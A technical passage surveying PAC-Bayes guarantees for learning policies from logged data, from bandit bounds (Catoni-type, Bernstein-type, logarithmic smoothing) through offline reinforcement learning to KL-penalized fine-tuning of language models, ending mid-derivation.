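Sakhi and colleagues prove that the Catoni-type bound is never looser than a slightly improved version of London and Sandler's, which would give 0.40 instead of 0.38 in the example. The proof shows where the older bound loses precision. Let kl(q||p) be the KL divergence between two coin flips that come up heads with probabilities q and p. With the best λ, the Catoni-type bound is equivalent to the statement that the expected loss p, on London and Sandler's rescaled scale, satisfies

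kl(average loss || p) ≤ K

McAllester's bound follows from this statement through a further inequality that replaces the variance of the loss with its average. In the example the average loss is 0.94, but if the loss never exceeds 1, its variance is at most 0.94 × 0.06, or 0.056. Using 0.056 instead of 0.94 makes the margin about four times narrower. In general, the leading part of the margin falls from √(2K)/τ to √(2V̂K/τ), so a small τ widens it much less.

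The new margin improves the dependence on τ, but with the best λ for each n, it still shrinks like 1/√n. Sakhi and colleagues also describe it as shrinking like 1/n, but their derivation fixes λ at 1/50, which lowers the guarantee by about 1% of the estimated reward no matter how long the log is.

### Measuring the weights instead of capping them

The Catoni-type bound allows for weights as large as 1/τ, even if few of them come close. If the new policy mostly takes actions that the logging policy took half the time, most weights are at most 2, and a bound that measured them could be tighter. Sakhi and colleagues derive such a bound, again in the style of Bernstein, for an estimate that subtracts a constant b from every reward:

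V̂_b(π) = b + (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ(rᵢ − b), where wᵢ = π(aᵢ|xᵢ)/max(π0(aᵢ|xᵢ), τ)

The constant is a simple control variate, a term that reduces the variance of an estimate without changing its average. Without clipping, the weights average 1, so the two appearances of b cancel on average. With b = 1/2, the numbers multiplied by the weights lie between −1/2 and 1/2, so their squares are at most 1/4 instead of 1. Sakhi and colleagues work with costs, so they write the constant as ξ = −b, which is −1/2 here.

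The bound uses two averages over the logged contexts:

S(π) = average of Σₐ π(a|x) · π0(a|x)/max(π0(a|x), τ)²

B(π) = average of Σₐ π(a|x) · max(0, 1 − π0(a|x)/τ)

S measures the spread of the weights. Where no clipping occurs, it is the average of 1/π0 over the actions that the new policy takes, and it never exceeds 1/τ. B measures how much clipping distorts the estimate. With probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

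V(π_Q) ≥ V̂_b(π_Q) − b · B(π_Q) − √{[KL(Q||P) + ln(4√n/δ)]/(2n)} − min over λ of {[KL(Q||P) + ln(2N/δ)]/(λn) + λ · c · g(λG) · S(π_Q)}

Here λ ranges over a list of N values fixed in advance, c is the larger of b² and (1 − b)², and G = (1 − b)/τ + b. The function g(u) = (eᵘ − 1 − u)/u² is close to 1/2 when u is small. The square root accounts for the limited sample of contexts. With a good λ, the last term is roughly √(2c · S · KL/n), apart from the logarithmic terms.

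The correction b · B is needed because clipping can now raise the estimate. If a policy takes only actions missing from the log, all its weights are zero and its estimated reward is b. B is 1 for that policy, so the correction reduces the estimate to zero.

Suppose again that the estimated reward is 0.6 at 10 nats, with τ = 0.1, 100 values of λ and no distortion from clipping. With b = 1/2, the bound guarantees 0.56 if S is 10, the highest possible value, and 0.58 if S is 2. With b = 0 and S at 10, it guarantees only 0.53, less than the Catoni-type bound does. Computing S and B requires the logging policy's probabilities for all actions in each context, while the Catoni-type bound requires only those of the recorded actions.

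### The test on four data sets

To optimize these bounds, Sakhi and colleagues use decision rules that take the action with the highest linear score, with normally distributed weights and no Gumbel noise. The probability of an action is then a one-dimensional integral that a computer can approximate well. They therefore don't need London and Sandler's lower bound on each probability, so the variance of the weights no longer has to be tiny and can stay near the prior's value of 1.

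The experiment used two image data sets with one label per image, Fashion-MNIST and EMNIST-b, and two data sets whose items can have several labels, NUS-WIDE-128 and Mediamill. The researchers trained a softmax logging policy on 5% of the training items and used it to label the rest. They rescaled its weights to vary it from almost uniformly random to sharply peaked. The prior was a normal distribution centred on the logging policy's weights, δ was 0.05, and τ was one divided by the number of actions.

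London and Sandler's bound did not certify an improvement in any setting and was vacuous on some data sets. The Catoni-type bound certified an improvement in most settings. It did best when the logging policy was close to uniform and sometimes failed on Fashion-MNIST and EMNIST-b when the logging policy was peaked. The Bernstein-type bound with ξ = −1/2 certified an improvement in every setting, though the Catoni-type bound gave a better guarantee on NUS-WIDE-128 with a nearly uniform logging policy. The bounds with the best guarantees also produced the policies with the highest test rewards, so the tighter bounds were better training objectives.

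For their survey, Flynn and colleagues ran independent experiments comparing PAC-Bayes bounds for bandits and found some of the lower bounds on reward "surprisingly tight". Maximizing such a bound produced randomized neural-network policies with competitive rewards and non-vacuous guarantees. Bounds for online learning, where the algorithm chooses actions as it learns, were all loose. Flynn and colleagues attribute the looseness to crude upper bounds on the variance of the weighted estimates.

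### Gentler ways to limit large weights

Clipping with τ = 0.1 gives an action logged with probability 0.001 the same weight as one logged with probability 0.05. Aouali (2026), in *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, points out that this discards information about which of the two the logging policy preferred. Exponential smoothing, a method that Aouali and others introduced in 2023, keeps the order by raising the logged probability to a power α between 0 and 1:

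w = π(a|x)/π0(a|x)^α

Implicit exploration, which Gabbianelli, Neu and Papini brought to learning from logs, adds a constant to the logged probability:

w = π(a|x)/[π0(a|x) + γ]

Logarithmic smoothing, the method that Sakhi and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies a logarithm to the weighted reward. In the version used for PAC-Bayes bounds, a record contributes

[π(a|x)/λ] · ln[1 + λr/π0(a|x)]

The next table shows how much a record with a reward of 1 contributes to the estimate, before division by n, for a policy that always takes the logged action.

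| Logged probability | No limit | Clipping, τ = 0.1 | Exponential smoothing, α = 0.8 | Implicit exploration, γ = 0.01 | Logarithmic smoothing, λ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 10 | 23 | 33 | 35 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 10 | 251 | 91 | 152 |

Aouali gives a PAC-Bayes bound for exponential smoothing that holds even without smoothing (α = 1), as long as the second moment of the weights is bounded. Bounds for clipping, by contrast, become infinite as τ goes to zero. The smoothing bound limits overestimates and underestimates equally, which Aouali considers a weakness because the two behave differently when the weights can be large.

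Researchers had usually tested each new kind of importance weight together with a new bound, which made it hard to tell how much the choice of weights mattered. *Unified PAC-Bayesian Study of Pessimism for Offline Policy Learning* (Aouali, Brunel and colleagues, 2024) proves a single bound that covers clipping, exponential smoothing, implicit exploration and other variants. It compares them under that bound and reports that standard ways of limiting the weights work well, contrary to common belief. Some of the improvement credited to new estimators may therefore have come from the bounds introduced with them.

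### Logarithmic smoothing

In their 2024 paper, Sakhi and colleagues reversed the usual order of work. They first derived a family of bounds that applies to many estimators, and then looked for the estimator that makes the bound tightest. If the bound uses only the first two moments of the weighted rewards, the best choice is to cap each weighted reward at 1/λ, which is a form of clipping. If it uses all moments, the result is the logarithmic estimate:

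V̂_λ(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ (1/λ) ln(1 + λwᵢrᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the ordinary importance weight. This estimate is not linear in the policy, so the PAC-Bayes bound uses the linear version given above. Call its average over the log V̂_lin(π). For any λ > 0 and any prior P fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

V(π_Q) ≥ (e^(λy) − 1)/λ ≥ y, where y = V̂_lin(π_Q) − [KL(Q||P) + ln(1/δ)]/(λn)

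The proof starts with a single decision rule h. Its weighted reward on a record is r/π0(a|x) if h agrees with the logged action and zero otherwise. This weighted reward has expected value V(h), so the ratio (1 + λ × weighted reward) / (1 + λV(h)) has expected value 1. Because the n records are independent, the product of their ratios also has expected value 1. This remains true after averaging over rules drawn from P, so by Markov's inequality the averaged product is at most 1/δ with probability at least 1 − δ.

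The last step, common to PAC-Bayes proofs, moves from P to Q. For any positive quantity, the average of its logarithm under Q is at most KL(Q||P) plus the logarithm of its average under P. Applying this to the product and rearranging gives the bound. The argument doesn't require a limit on the weights, so it needs neither τ nor rescaling.

The bound is also at least as tight as the corresponding bound for implicit exploration. With γ = λ/2, both subtract the same margin, but (1/λ) ln(1 + λr/π0) is at least r/(π0 + λ/2) when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

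In one experiment, Sakhi and colleagues compared the guaranteed and true rewards of a fixed policy on a data set with 18 possible labels. With 256 records, the guaranteed reward was 36% below the true reward using logarithmic smoothing, 37% below using implicit exploration, and 92% below using the empirical Bernstein bound that Swaminathan and Joachims had used. With 16,384 records, the gaps were 3.5%, 4.1% and 13.8%.

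They then tested learning on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST, EMNIST-b and NUS-WIDE-128. On each data set, they used five logging policies, from diffuse to peaked, with ten logs per policy, for a total of 200 scenarios. Maximizing the new bound guaranteed, on average, 26.3% of the possible improvement from the logging policy's reward to a perfect reward of 1, and the resulting policies actually achieved 36.8%. If the logging policy earns 0.5, that means a guaranteed reward of 0.63 and an actual reward of 0.68. The guarantee was higher than those from clipping, exponential smoothing and implicit exploration, but the policies trained with implicit exploration performed about equally well.

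### Divergence from the prior and spread of the weights

All these bounds contain the parameter KL and some measure of how large the weights can be. In the comparison below, D is KL(Q||P) plus each bound's logarithmic terms, and the distortion from clipping or smoothing is omitted where a bound lists it separately. With the best λ, the leading parts of the margins are approximately as follows.

| Bound | Margin |
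|---|---|
| London and Sandler | √(2D/n)/τ |
| Catoni-type | √(2V̂D/(τn)) |
| Bernstein-type, b = 1/2 | √(D/(2n)) + √(S · D/(2n)) |
| Exponential smoothing (W = second moments of the smoothed weights) | √(D/(2n)) + √(2W · D/n) |
| Implicit exploration and logarithmic smoothing | at most √(2S · D/n) |

The first two bounds use the cap 1/τ as a crude measure of spread. The bound in the last row has no separate penalty for spread because its estimate already includes it, falling further below the unsmoothed estimate when the weights are large. In each bound the divergence multiplies the spread, so a large value of either can make the guarantee useless.

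Suppose the new policy takes only actions that each had probability p under the logging policy, so that S = 1/p. The table gives the guaranteed reward from logarithmic smoothing for 100,000 records, rewards of 0 or 1, an unsmoothed estimate of 0.6 and δ = 0.05, using the best λ in each case.

| KL(Q‖P), in nats | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.593 | 0.582 | 0.542 |
| 10 | 0.585 | 0.562 | 0.484 |
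| 100 | 0.559 | 0.498 | 0.314 |

At a KL divergence of 10 nats, the guarantee is 0.10 lower for actions logged 1% of the time than for actions logged half the time. With p = 0.1, increasing the divergence from 0 to 10 nats lowers the guarantee by 0.02.

The KL term accounts for using the data to search for a policy. It disappears if someone picks the policy before seeing the log, but the policy's estimate is still unreliable if it takes actions that are rare in the log. The spread term depends directly on the logging policy and gives the statistical reason to prefer actions that the log covers well. The KL term depends on the logging policy only if the learner centres the prior there. Flynn and colleagues found that bounds on reward were especially tight when the prior depended on the data. Such a prior can be fitted on one part of the log and the bound computed on the rest, so the best centre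 for the KL penalty may be a policy other than the logging policy.

The spread term S doesn't measure distance from the logging policy either, since it is lowest for the policy that always takes the logging policy's most probable action. If no clipping occurs and the new policy equals π0, S is the sum of π0(a|x)/π0(a|x) over all actions, which is the number of actions. In the earlier example with two actions, where the logging policy takes B 2% of the time, S is 2 for the logging policy, 1.02 for "always A" and 50 for "always B".

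This happens because PAC-Bayes bounds treat a policy as a mixture of deterministic rules, each with weights of either zero or 1/π0. The logging policy's own weights are all 1, so their second moment is 1. Minimizing S alone would make the logging policy less random, and the KL term with a prior centred on π0 counteracts this.

Maximizing a guaranteed value instead of an estimated one goes by the name of pessimism. Sakhi and colleagues show that with logarithmic smoothing, the learned policy falls short of the best policy π* in its class, which corresponds to Q*, by at most

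λ · S_λ(π*) + 2[KL(Q*||P) + ln(2/δ)]/(λn)

where S_λ(π*) is the average of r²/(π0 + λr) over the actions that π* takes. Only the best policy's spread and divergence matter. The log must cover that policy's actions, but it can say little about bad policies, because their low guarantees keep the learner from choosing them.

### Collecting new data after each update

Companies usually update a policy many times, and each deployed version produces new records. *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* (Haddouche and Sakhi, 2026) extends the method to this situation. After each batch, the learner retrains on all records so far, dividing by the probabilities of the policy that produced each record. With batches of m records, the margin after k batches is [KL(Q||P) + ln(1/δ)]/(λkm). The guarantee holds after every batch simultaneously, so the learner need not divide δ among the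 updates.

The prior stays centred on the first policy, while the weights depend on all the policies deployed so far. If these policies approach the best one, the average spread that limits the shortfall shrinks, but not to zero, because the weighted rewards would still contribute a second moment even if a deterministic best policy had collected all the data.

Haddouche and Sakhi remove this remaining term by estimating the improvement directly. Their adjusted estimate in effect applies the logarithm to (w − 1)r, whose average is the difference in value between the new policy and the logging policy. When both policies always take the same action, w is 1 and this quantity is zero. The adjusted method can converge faster if the learned policies always give the best action some minimum probability and the best action is clearly better than the others in a share of contexts.

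They tested both versions starting from a uniformly random policy, with the total number of interactions fixed. The correct label earned a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, and any other label did so with probability 0.2.

| Number of batches | MNIST, original | MNIST, adjusted | CIFAR-100, original | CIFAR-100, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.674 | 0.678 | 0.197 | 0.207 |
| 5 | 0.758 | 0.766 | 0.344 | 0.380 |
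| 10 | 0.782 | 0.791 | 0.406 | 0.455 |
| 100 | 0.781 | 0.789 | 0.508 | 0.558 |

On CIFAR-100, choosing among the 100 labels at random earns a reward of 0.206, and learning from a single batch did essentially no better. Splitting the same number of interactions into 100 batches raised the reward to 0.558, because collecting data with better policies made the useful actions common in the log.

### Very large action sets

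A certificate requires a lot of data when the logging policy spreads its choices over many actions. If it chooses uniformly among a million actions, S is a million for every policy. At 10 nats and an estimated reward of 0.6, reducing the margin of logarithmic smoothing to 0.1 would then take more than a billion records.

Aouali argues in the thesis that, with large action sets, objectives built on importance weighting become so hard to optimize that this limits performance more than the quality of the estimate does. Aouali recommends objectives that weight the logarithm of the policy's probability for each logged action, as London and Sandler's second objective does. On data sets with up to a million actions, these objectives consistently outperformed more sophisticated estimators. Their advantage comes from being easy to optimize and does not depend on a tight bound.

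## The same argument for decisions made in sequence

A system that makes ten decisions in a row, with five options each time, has almost ten million possible sequences of actions. Treating each sequence as one action would therefore quickly run into the problem of large action sets.

Reinforcement learning treats sequential decision problems as Markov decision processes. At each step, the policy observes a state s, takes an action a and receives a reward. The next state depends only on the current state and action, plus chance. One run through the process, such as a robot's attempt to walk or a patient's course of treatment, is called a trajectory. The goal is a high total reward, often with a discount factor γ below 1, so that a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one.

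### Weights that multiply

Suppose each record in the log is a whole trajectory. Its probability is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel, which leaves the importance weight

w = Πₜ π(aₜ|sₜ)/π0(aₜ|sₜ)

The logarithm of w is a sum over steps, so the KL divergence between the two policies' trajectory distributions is the sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over the states that the new policy visits. The second moment of the weights multiplies across steps instead. In the earlier example, the logging policy picks B 2% of the time and the new policy picks it 10% of the time. One decision has a KL divergence of 0.084 nats and a second moment of 1.327. Fifty independent decisions have a divergence of 4.2 nats and a second moment of about 1.4 million.

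If many steps each contribute a little, ln w is often close to normally distributed. It is exactly normal if both policies draw every action from normal distributions with the same variance and means a fixed distance apart. Let ln w have mean m and variance v under the logging policy. The weights average 1, which requires m = −v/2. Switching to the new policy's trajectories raises the mean of ln w by v, to v/2, and this mean is the KL divergence. Therefore

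KL = v/2, and second moment = exp(2m + 2v) = exp(v) = exp(2 · KL)

The table applies this formula to trajectories of 500 steps.

| KL per step, in nats | KL per trajectory | Second moment of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| 0.005 | 2.5 | 148 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 22,000 |
| 0.02 | 10 | 485 million |

As a rule of thumb, n logged trajectories are worth n divided by the second moment in trajectories from the new policy. A log of 100,000 trajectories is then worth about 37,000 at a divergence of 0.001 nats per step, but only about 5 at 0.01 nats. With normally distributed actions, these divergences correspond to shifting the mean action by 0.045 and 0.14 standard deviations. To keep the second moment constant, the divergence per step must be inversely proportional to the trajectory's length.

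The log-normal formula is a special case, but KL always sets a lower limit on the second moment. The second moment equals the average weight under the new policy. By Jensen's inequality, the average of exp(ln w) is at least exp of the average of ln w, so

second moment ≥ exp(KL)

There is no matching upper limit. For the 50 decisions between A and B, the log-normal formula gives about 4,600, but the actual value is 1.4 million.

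The spread term S in the bandit bounds can also grow when decisions are made in sequence, which makes the bounds harder to use. When the new policy is the logging policy, S equals the number of actions for a single decision, but it equals the number of possible action sequences if the policy draws a fresh rule at every step.

### Learning values one step at a time

Offline reinforcement learning, which learns policies from a fixed log, usually avoids trajectory weights. Many methods instead estimate the action value q(s,a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation

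q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · E[q(s′,a′)]

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that the new policy takes there. A learner can fit this equation to single steps, so no long products arise.

The same difficulty arises with the next action, a′. If the log has no record of a′ in that state, its fitted value is an extrapolation. A policy chosen to maximize fitted values tends to pick actions whose values are too high, and the next round of fitting carries the error back to earlier states. Two common kinds of remedy are to penalize the policy for moving away from the logging policy, which this literature calls the behaviour policy, and to lower the estimated values where there is little data.

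### Penalizing divergence from the logging policy

Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, put many methods of the first kind into one framework, behavior regularized actor critic (BRAC). With KL as the divergence, its objective is

maximize E[ Σₜ γᵗ · (rₜ − α · KL(π(·|sₜ) || π0(·|sₜ))) ]

Without discounting, this is the expected total reward minus α times the KL divergence between trajectory distributions. In a simpler variant, the policy update includes the penalty for the current step, but the action values exclude future penalties. If π0 is unknown, BRAC fits a policy to the logged actions and uses it in place of π0, much as London and Sandler do for bandits.

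Wu and colleagues tested the framework on four simulated robots, using five logs of a million steps for each robot. The logs came from partially trained policies with added noise. On most logs, a fixed α and an α that adapted during training both gave much better policies than the partially trained ones, and the fixed α did slightly better than the adaptive one. But the researchers chose α and the learning rate by running the learned policies in the environment, which a purely offline learner cannot do. The experiments show that a well-chosen penalty works, but not how to choose it from the log.

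The penalty also does not guarantee accurate values. *BRAC+* (2021) shows mathematically that, under mild assumptions, the learned values can diverge even when the policy update contains such a penalty. To counter this, it adds a penalty on the gradient of the value function.

### Subtracting the uncertainty

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, take the second approach. Their pessimistic value iteration starts at the last of H steps and works backwards. At each step h it computes

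q̂ₕ(s,a) = estimate of [reward + value of the next state] − Γₕ(s,a)

and chooses the action with the highest q̂ₕ. The penalty Γ must be large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, it exceeds the error of the bracketed estimate for every state and action at once. If so, the learned policy π̂ falls short of the optimal policy π* by at most

2 · Σₕ E[Γₕ(sₕ,aₕ)], averaged over the trajectories of π*

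Let ι be the amount by which q̂ understates the correct reward plus next value. Since the estimate is wrong by at most Γ and the method subtracts Γ, ι lies between 0 and 2Γ. Jin and colleagues show that the shortfall of π̂ is at most the total of ι along the trajectories of π* minus its total along those of π̂. The second total cannot be negative, so dropping it leaves a valid bound. Without the penalty, ι could be negative for actions that look good by luck, and π̂ would favor those actions.

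As with logarithmic smoothing, the log therefore only has to cover the optimal policy well, a condition called single-policy concentrability. For linear Markov decision processes, in which rewards and transitions are linear in known features, Jin and colleagues prove that no method can do better in the worst case, except by factors that depend on the number of features and the episode length. They place no limit on how far the learned policy may move from the logging policy, and the log can come from a policy that changed as it learned.

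The two-action example illustrates this freedom. Its log of 1,000 rounds has 980 records of A and 20 of B. Suppose their average rewards equal the true means of 0.4 and 0.5. A standard penalty that is valid for both actions with 95% probability is √(2.2/N) for an action with N records. Subtracting it leaves 0.35 for A and 0.17 for B, so the learner picks A. With 100,000 rounds in the same proportions, the reduced values are 0.40 and 0.47, so the learner always picks B, a policy with a KL divergence of 3.9 nats from the logging policy. With a KL penalty whose coefficient is fixed at 0.1, the learner would pick B only 5% of the time, however long the log.

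Long sequences can still require many samples for adequate coverage. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) uses a coefficient to measure how well the data cover the states visited by the target policy. The number of samples needed grows with this coefficient, and if it is infinite, consistent improvement is impossible without further assumptions. The coefficient compares how often the target and logging policies reach a state, so it need not grow with every step as trajectory weights do. But it can also grow exponentially if a state can only be reached through one particular series of choices and the logging policy rarely makes all of them.

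### When the two approaches coincide

The survey *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) treats both approaches as ways to implement pessimism. For a single state, writing out the KL divergence shows the connection:

E[q(s,a)] − α · KL(π||π0) = E[q(s,a) − α · ln(1/π0(a|s))] + α · entropy of π

Applying the KL penalty is the same as subtracting α · ln(1/π0) from each action's value and adding a bonus for randomness. *Know Your Boundaries* (2022) proves that KL regularization is equivalent in this way to penalizing action values if a normalizing constant varies little from state to state.

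The two approaches coincide when the uncertainty of each value equals α · ln(1/π0), up to a constant for each state. Count-based uncertainty does not have this form. For the KL penalty to match it, α would have to fall like 1/√n as the log grows, as in the bandit bounds. Count-based uncertainty also rises faster than ln(1/π0) as actions become rarer. Going from an action logged 2% of the time to one logged 0.1% of the time multiplies ln(1/π0) by 1.8 and the count-based penalty by 4.5, so a KL penalty that is right for the first action is too small for the second.

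Other penalties track the spread of the weights more closely. For conservative Q-learning, a widely used offline method, *Know Your Boundaries* gives a penalty proportional to π/π0 − 1. The average of π/π0 − 1 under the new policy is one less than the second moment of the single-step weights.

### The first PAC-Bayes bounds for Markov decision processes

Fard and Pineau (2010), in *PAC-Bayesian Model Selection for Reinforcement Learning*, derived the first PAC-Bayes bounds for learning from a fixed set of transitions. One of their bounds uses a prior over models of the environment and the other a prior over action values. In the second, the learner draws a value function from the posterior, and its expected largest error is at most its expected largest violation of the estimated Bellman equation, divided by 1 − γ, plus

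[c/(1 − γ)] · √{ [KL + ln(|S| · |A| · N/δ)] / [2(N − 1)] }

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, c is the range of the values, and N is the number of records for the least sampled state–action pair. The log must therefore cover every action in every state, which is much more coverage than pessimism requires. The bound also assumes independent samples.

With 45 states, 4 actions, 20 records per pair, γ = 0.9, c = 1 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 5.4 even at zero KL, although the values span a range of only 1. Fard and Pineau used optimistic constants in their experiments, so their bound helped them choose how much to trust the prior but did not certify the result.

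*PAC-Bayesian Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Fard, Pineau and Szepesvári, 2012) extended the approach to continuous states and to dependent data from the policy being evaluated. Both papers tested whether a value function learned in one environment was a useful prior in another. The first used a grid with puddles to avoid, and the second used mountain car, where a weak car has to climb a hill. The table shows regret for the grid and squared error for mountain car, so lower is better in both.

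| New environment | Data only | Full Bayesian use of the prior | PAC-Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, similar map | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Grid, different map | 0.19 | 1.16 | 0.22 |
| Mountain car, similar | 2.35 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Mountain car, different reward | 0.03 | 2.38 | 0.07 |

The PAC-Bayes method made use of the prior when it was helpful, and a misleading prior had little effect. The prior in these tests describes the value of actions, so it can be good or bad regardless of which policy collected the data.

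### Dependent data

Steps within a trajectory are not independent. If a robot falls over in the first second, hundreds of later records may show it lying on the floor, and together they contain little more information than one record.

One approach to dependent samples uses martingales, sequences whose expected next value, given the past, equals the current value. *PAC-Bayesian Analysis of Martingales and Multiarmed Bandits* (2011) helped extend PAC-Bayes theory to such samples. The approach suits bandits because, as Flynn and colleagues explain, the accumulated error of an importance-weighted estimate is a martingale even if earlier rewards influenced later actions. Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, argue that reinforcement learning does not naturally produce martingales. They instead use the mixing time, roughly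 the number of steps after which the starting state no longer matters.

Their bound, first released in 2025, covers T independent trajectories of H steps with rewards between 0 and R_max. With probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior Q over policy parameters satisfies

V(Q) ≥ V̂(Q) − √{ [R_max² · (1 − γ^(2H)) / (T · (1 − γ²))] · t_mix · [KL(Q||P) + ln(√2/δ)] }

where t_mix is a constant proportional to the mixing time. The proof measures how much the estimated return can change when one step changes, and a concentration inequality for Markov chains turns this into a margin. Because it bounds the return directly instead of going through the Bellman equation, the number of trajectories required grows like 1/(1 − γ). By their account, it grows like 1/(1 − γ)⁴ in the bound of Fard and colleagues. With γ = 0.99, that is a factor of 100 instead of 100 million.

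The next table gives the margin as a share of the highest possible return for 100 trajectories of 500 steps, with γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1, the settings Zitouni and colleagues used in their experiments. It assumes all importance weights are 1. The last row applies an ordinary PAC-Bayes bound that treats each trajectory as one independent record.

| | KL = 0 | KL = 10 | KL = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| t_mix = 10 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
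| t_mix = 100 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| t_mix = 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 2.29 |
| One record per trajectory | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.73 |

The new bound is much tighter if the process mixes quickly. Once t_mix is well above 100, the ordinary bound is better, and it does not require knowing the mixing time. Zitouni and colleagues estimate the mixing time from how long rewards stay correlated, and acknowledge that an underestimate makes the certificate tighter than is justified.

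The bound is less secure when another policy collected the data. The proof bounds the effect of changing one step by the discounted reward at that step, which is correct if the evaluated policy produced the trajectories. With importance weights, changing one action can reduce the weight of the whole trajectory from 1 to 0, removing every reward in it. Zitouni and colleagues assume that the weighted rewards stay between 0 and R_max, but they can still all change together. The margin therefore does not account for the spread of the weights, which is the main difficulty with long trajectories.

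### Certificates for simulated robots

Zitouni and colleagues built the bound into Soft Actor-Critic, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Every 20,000 steps, their version collects 100 new trajectories with the current policy, uses some of them to adjust the posterior, and computes a certificate on the rest. The posterior is a normal distribution centred on the current policy's parameters. The prior is a moving average of earlier posteriors, which keeps the KL term from growing too large during training. This prior is still valid because the algorithm fixes it before collecting the new trajectories.

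They tested the method on four simulated robots called HalfCheetah, Ant, Hopper and Walker2d. On HalfCheetah, the certificate became informative within the first 100,000 of a million training steps and then tightened further. They report similar patterns for the other three, and returns competitive with the unmodified algorithm's. They show the certificates as curves, without a table of values, so it is difficult to compare their tightness with the bandit results.

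Each certificate may also fail with probability 0.1, so the roughly 50 certificates in a training run are not guaranteed to hold simultaneously with probability 0.9. The implementation replaces the importance weights with normalized ones. Clipped weights can only lower the estimated return, but normalized weights can exceed the true ones and raise it. The error may be small because the data come from the centre of the posterior, but the theorem does not cover it.

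Zitouni and colleagues cite other recent uses of PAC-Bayes bounds. Tasdighi and others (2025) derive a training objective for exploration, and Zhang and others use the bounds for learning a series of tasks. *Empirical PAC-Bayes Bounds for Markov Chains* (Karagulyan and Alquier, 2025) replaces the mixing time with a related quantity, the pseudo-spectral gap. Zitouni and colleagues expect this to give tighter bounds where the gap can be estimated, but estimating it from data alone currently requires a finite number of states or a specific parametric model.

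### Where each method centres its penalty

Only some of these methods pull the learner toward the policy that collected the data.

| Work | Centre of the prior or penalty | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|
| London and Sandler; Sakhi and colleagues (bandits) | Logging policy | Logging policy |
| Wu and colleagues | Logging policy, or a copy fitted to the log | Logging policy |
| Jin and colleagues | None | Any policy, even one that changed over time |
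| Fard and Pineau | Prior guess about the environment or action values | Independent samples of transitions |
| Fard and colleagues | Values learned in another task | Policy being evaluated |
| Zitouni and colleagues | Average of earlier policies | Current policy |

None of the three PAC-Bayes results for Markov decision processes uses the logging policy as its prior. Zitouni and colleagues' theorem allows any prior fixed in advance, including the logging policy, but that choice would reduce the KL term only if the logging policy were closer to the final posterior than other priors would be. BRAC penalizes divergence from the logging policy but has no PAC-Bayes guarantee.

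## The view that the justification carries over to language models

The bandit bounds give the clearest support for a penalty centred on the logging policy, and one step in their proofs applies to language models almost unchanged.

A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, and most responses that a language model could write are unlike any in that data, so the reward model has to extrapolate. If the reference policy wrote the responses that the judges compared (whether it did is a separate question), then a response it often writes has similar responses in the data, and one it almost never writes has few. The further a tuned policy moves from the reference, the more its measured reward depends on extrapolation, which the KL penalty discourages. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) describes the danger as a feedback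 loop in which the policy, as it improves, drifts to responses where the reward model is less reliable, and further optimization amplifies the errors there.

The penalty is also easy to compute. Count-based uncertainty estimates require repeated records, and hardly any long response occurs twice, but the reference policy assigns an exact probability to every response. The KL penalty is larger for responses with a low probability under that policy, so it can substitute for an uncertainty estimate that nobody knows how to compute directly.

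### A limit on the reward model's error

The reward model's error is e(x,y) = r̂(x,y) − r*(x,y), where r*(x,y) is the reward that the developers intend. The developers can measure the average of r̂ under the new policy π, but they care about the average of r*. They therefore need to know how large the average error under π can be, given the errors under π_ref.

The algebra behind the closed-form optimum of fine-tuning also answers this question. For any function f of the response, let π_f be the reference policy reweighted by exp(f). Then

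E_π[f] − KL(π||π_ref) = ln E_ref[exp(f)] − KL(π||π_f)

The last divergence is never negative, so

E_π[f] ≤ KL(π||π_ref) + ln E_ref[exp(f)]

This change-of-measure inequality follows from the Donsker–Varadhan formula, which *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026) also applies to KL-penalized fine-tuning. It is also the last step of PAC-Bayes proofs, where the distributions are over decision rules instead of responses. With many prompts, the divergence becomes the output KL.

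Now set f = λ(e − ē), where ē is the mean error under the reference policy and λ is any positive number. Dividing by λ gives

E_π[e] − ē ≤ KL(π||π_ref)/λ + (1/λ) · ln E_ref[exp(λ(e − ē))]

The last term contains an exponential moment of the error, which gives large errors a great deal of weight. The error is called sub-Gaussian with scale σ if this term is at most λσ²/2 for every λ, as it is for a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best choice, λ = √(2 · KL)/σ, then yields

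E_π[e] ≤ ē + σ · √(2 · KL(π||π_ref))

With a scale of 0.1 and a divergence of 5 nats, the mean error can rise by at most 0.1 · √10, or about 0.32. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves this inequality for the reward, but the proof works for any sub-Gaussian function of the response, including the error. Mroueh also shows that picking the highest-scoring of n responses from the reference policy gives a divergence of at most ln n − (n − 1)/n. Five nats therefore corresponds to picking the best of about 400 responses.

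If λ stays fixed and β = 1/λ, the inequality becomes a guarantee that contains the fine-tuning objective:

E_π[r*] ≥ {E_π[r̂] − β · KL(π||π_ref)} − ē − σ²/(2β)

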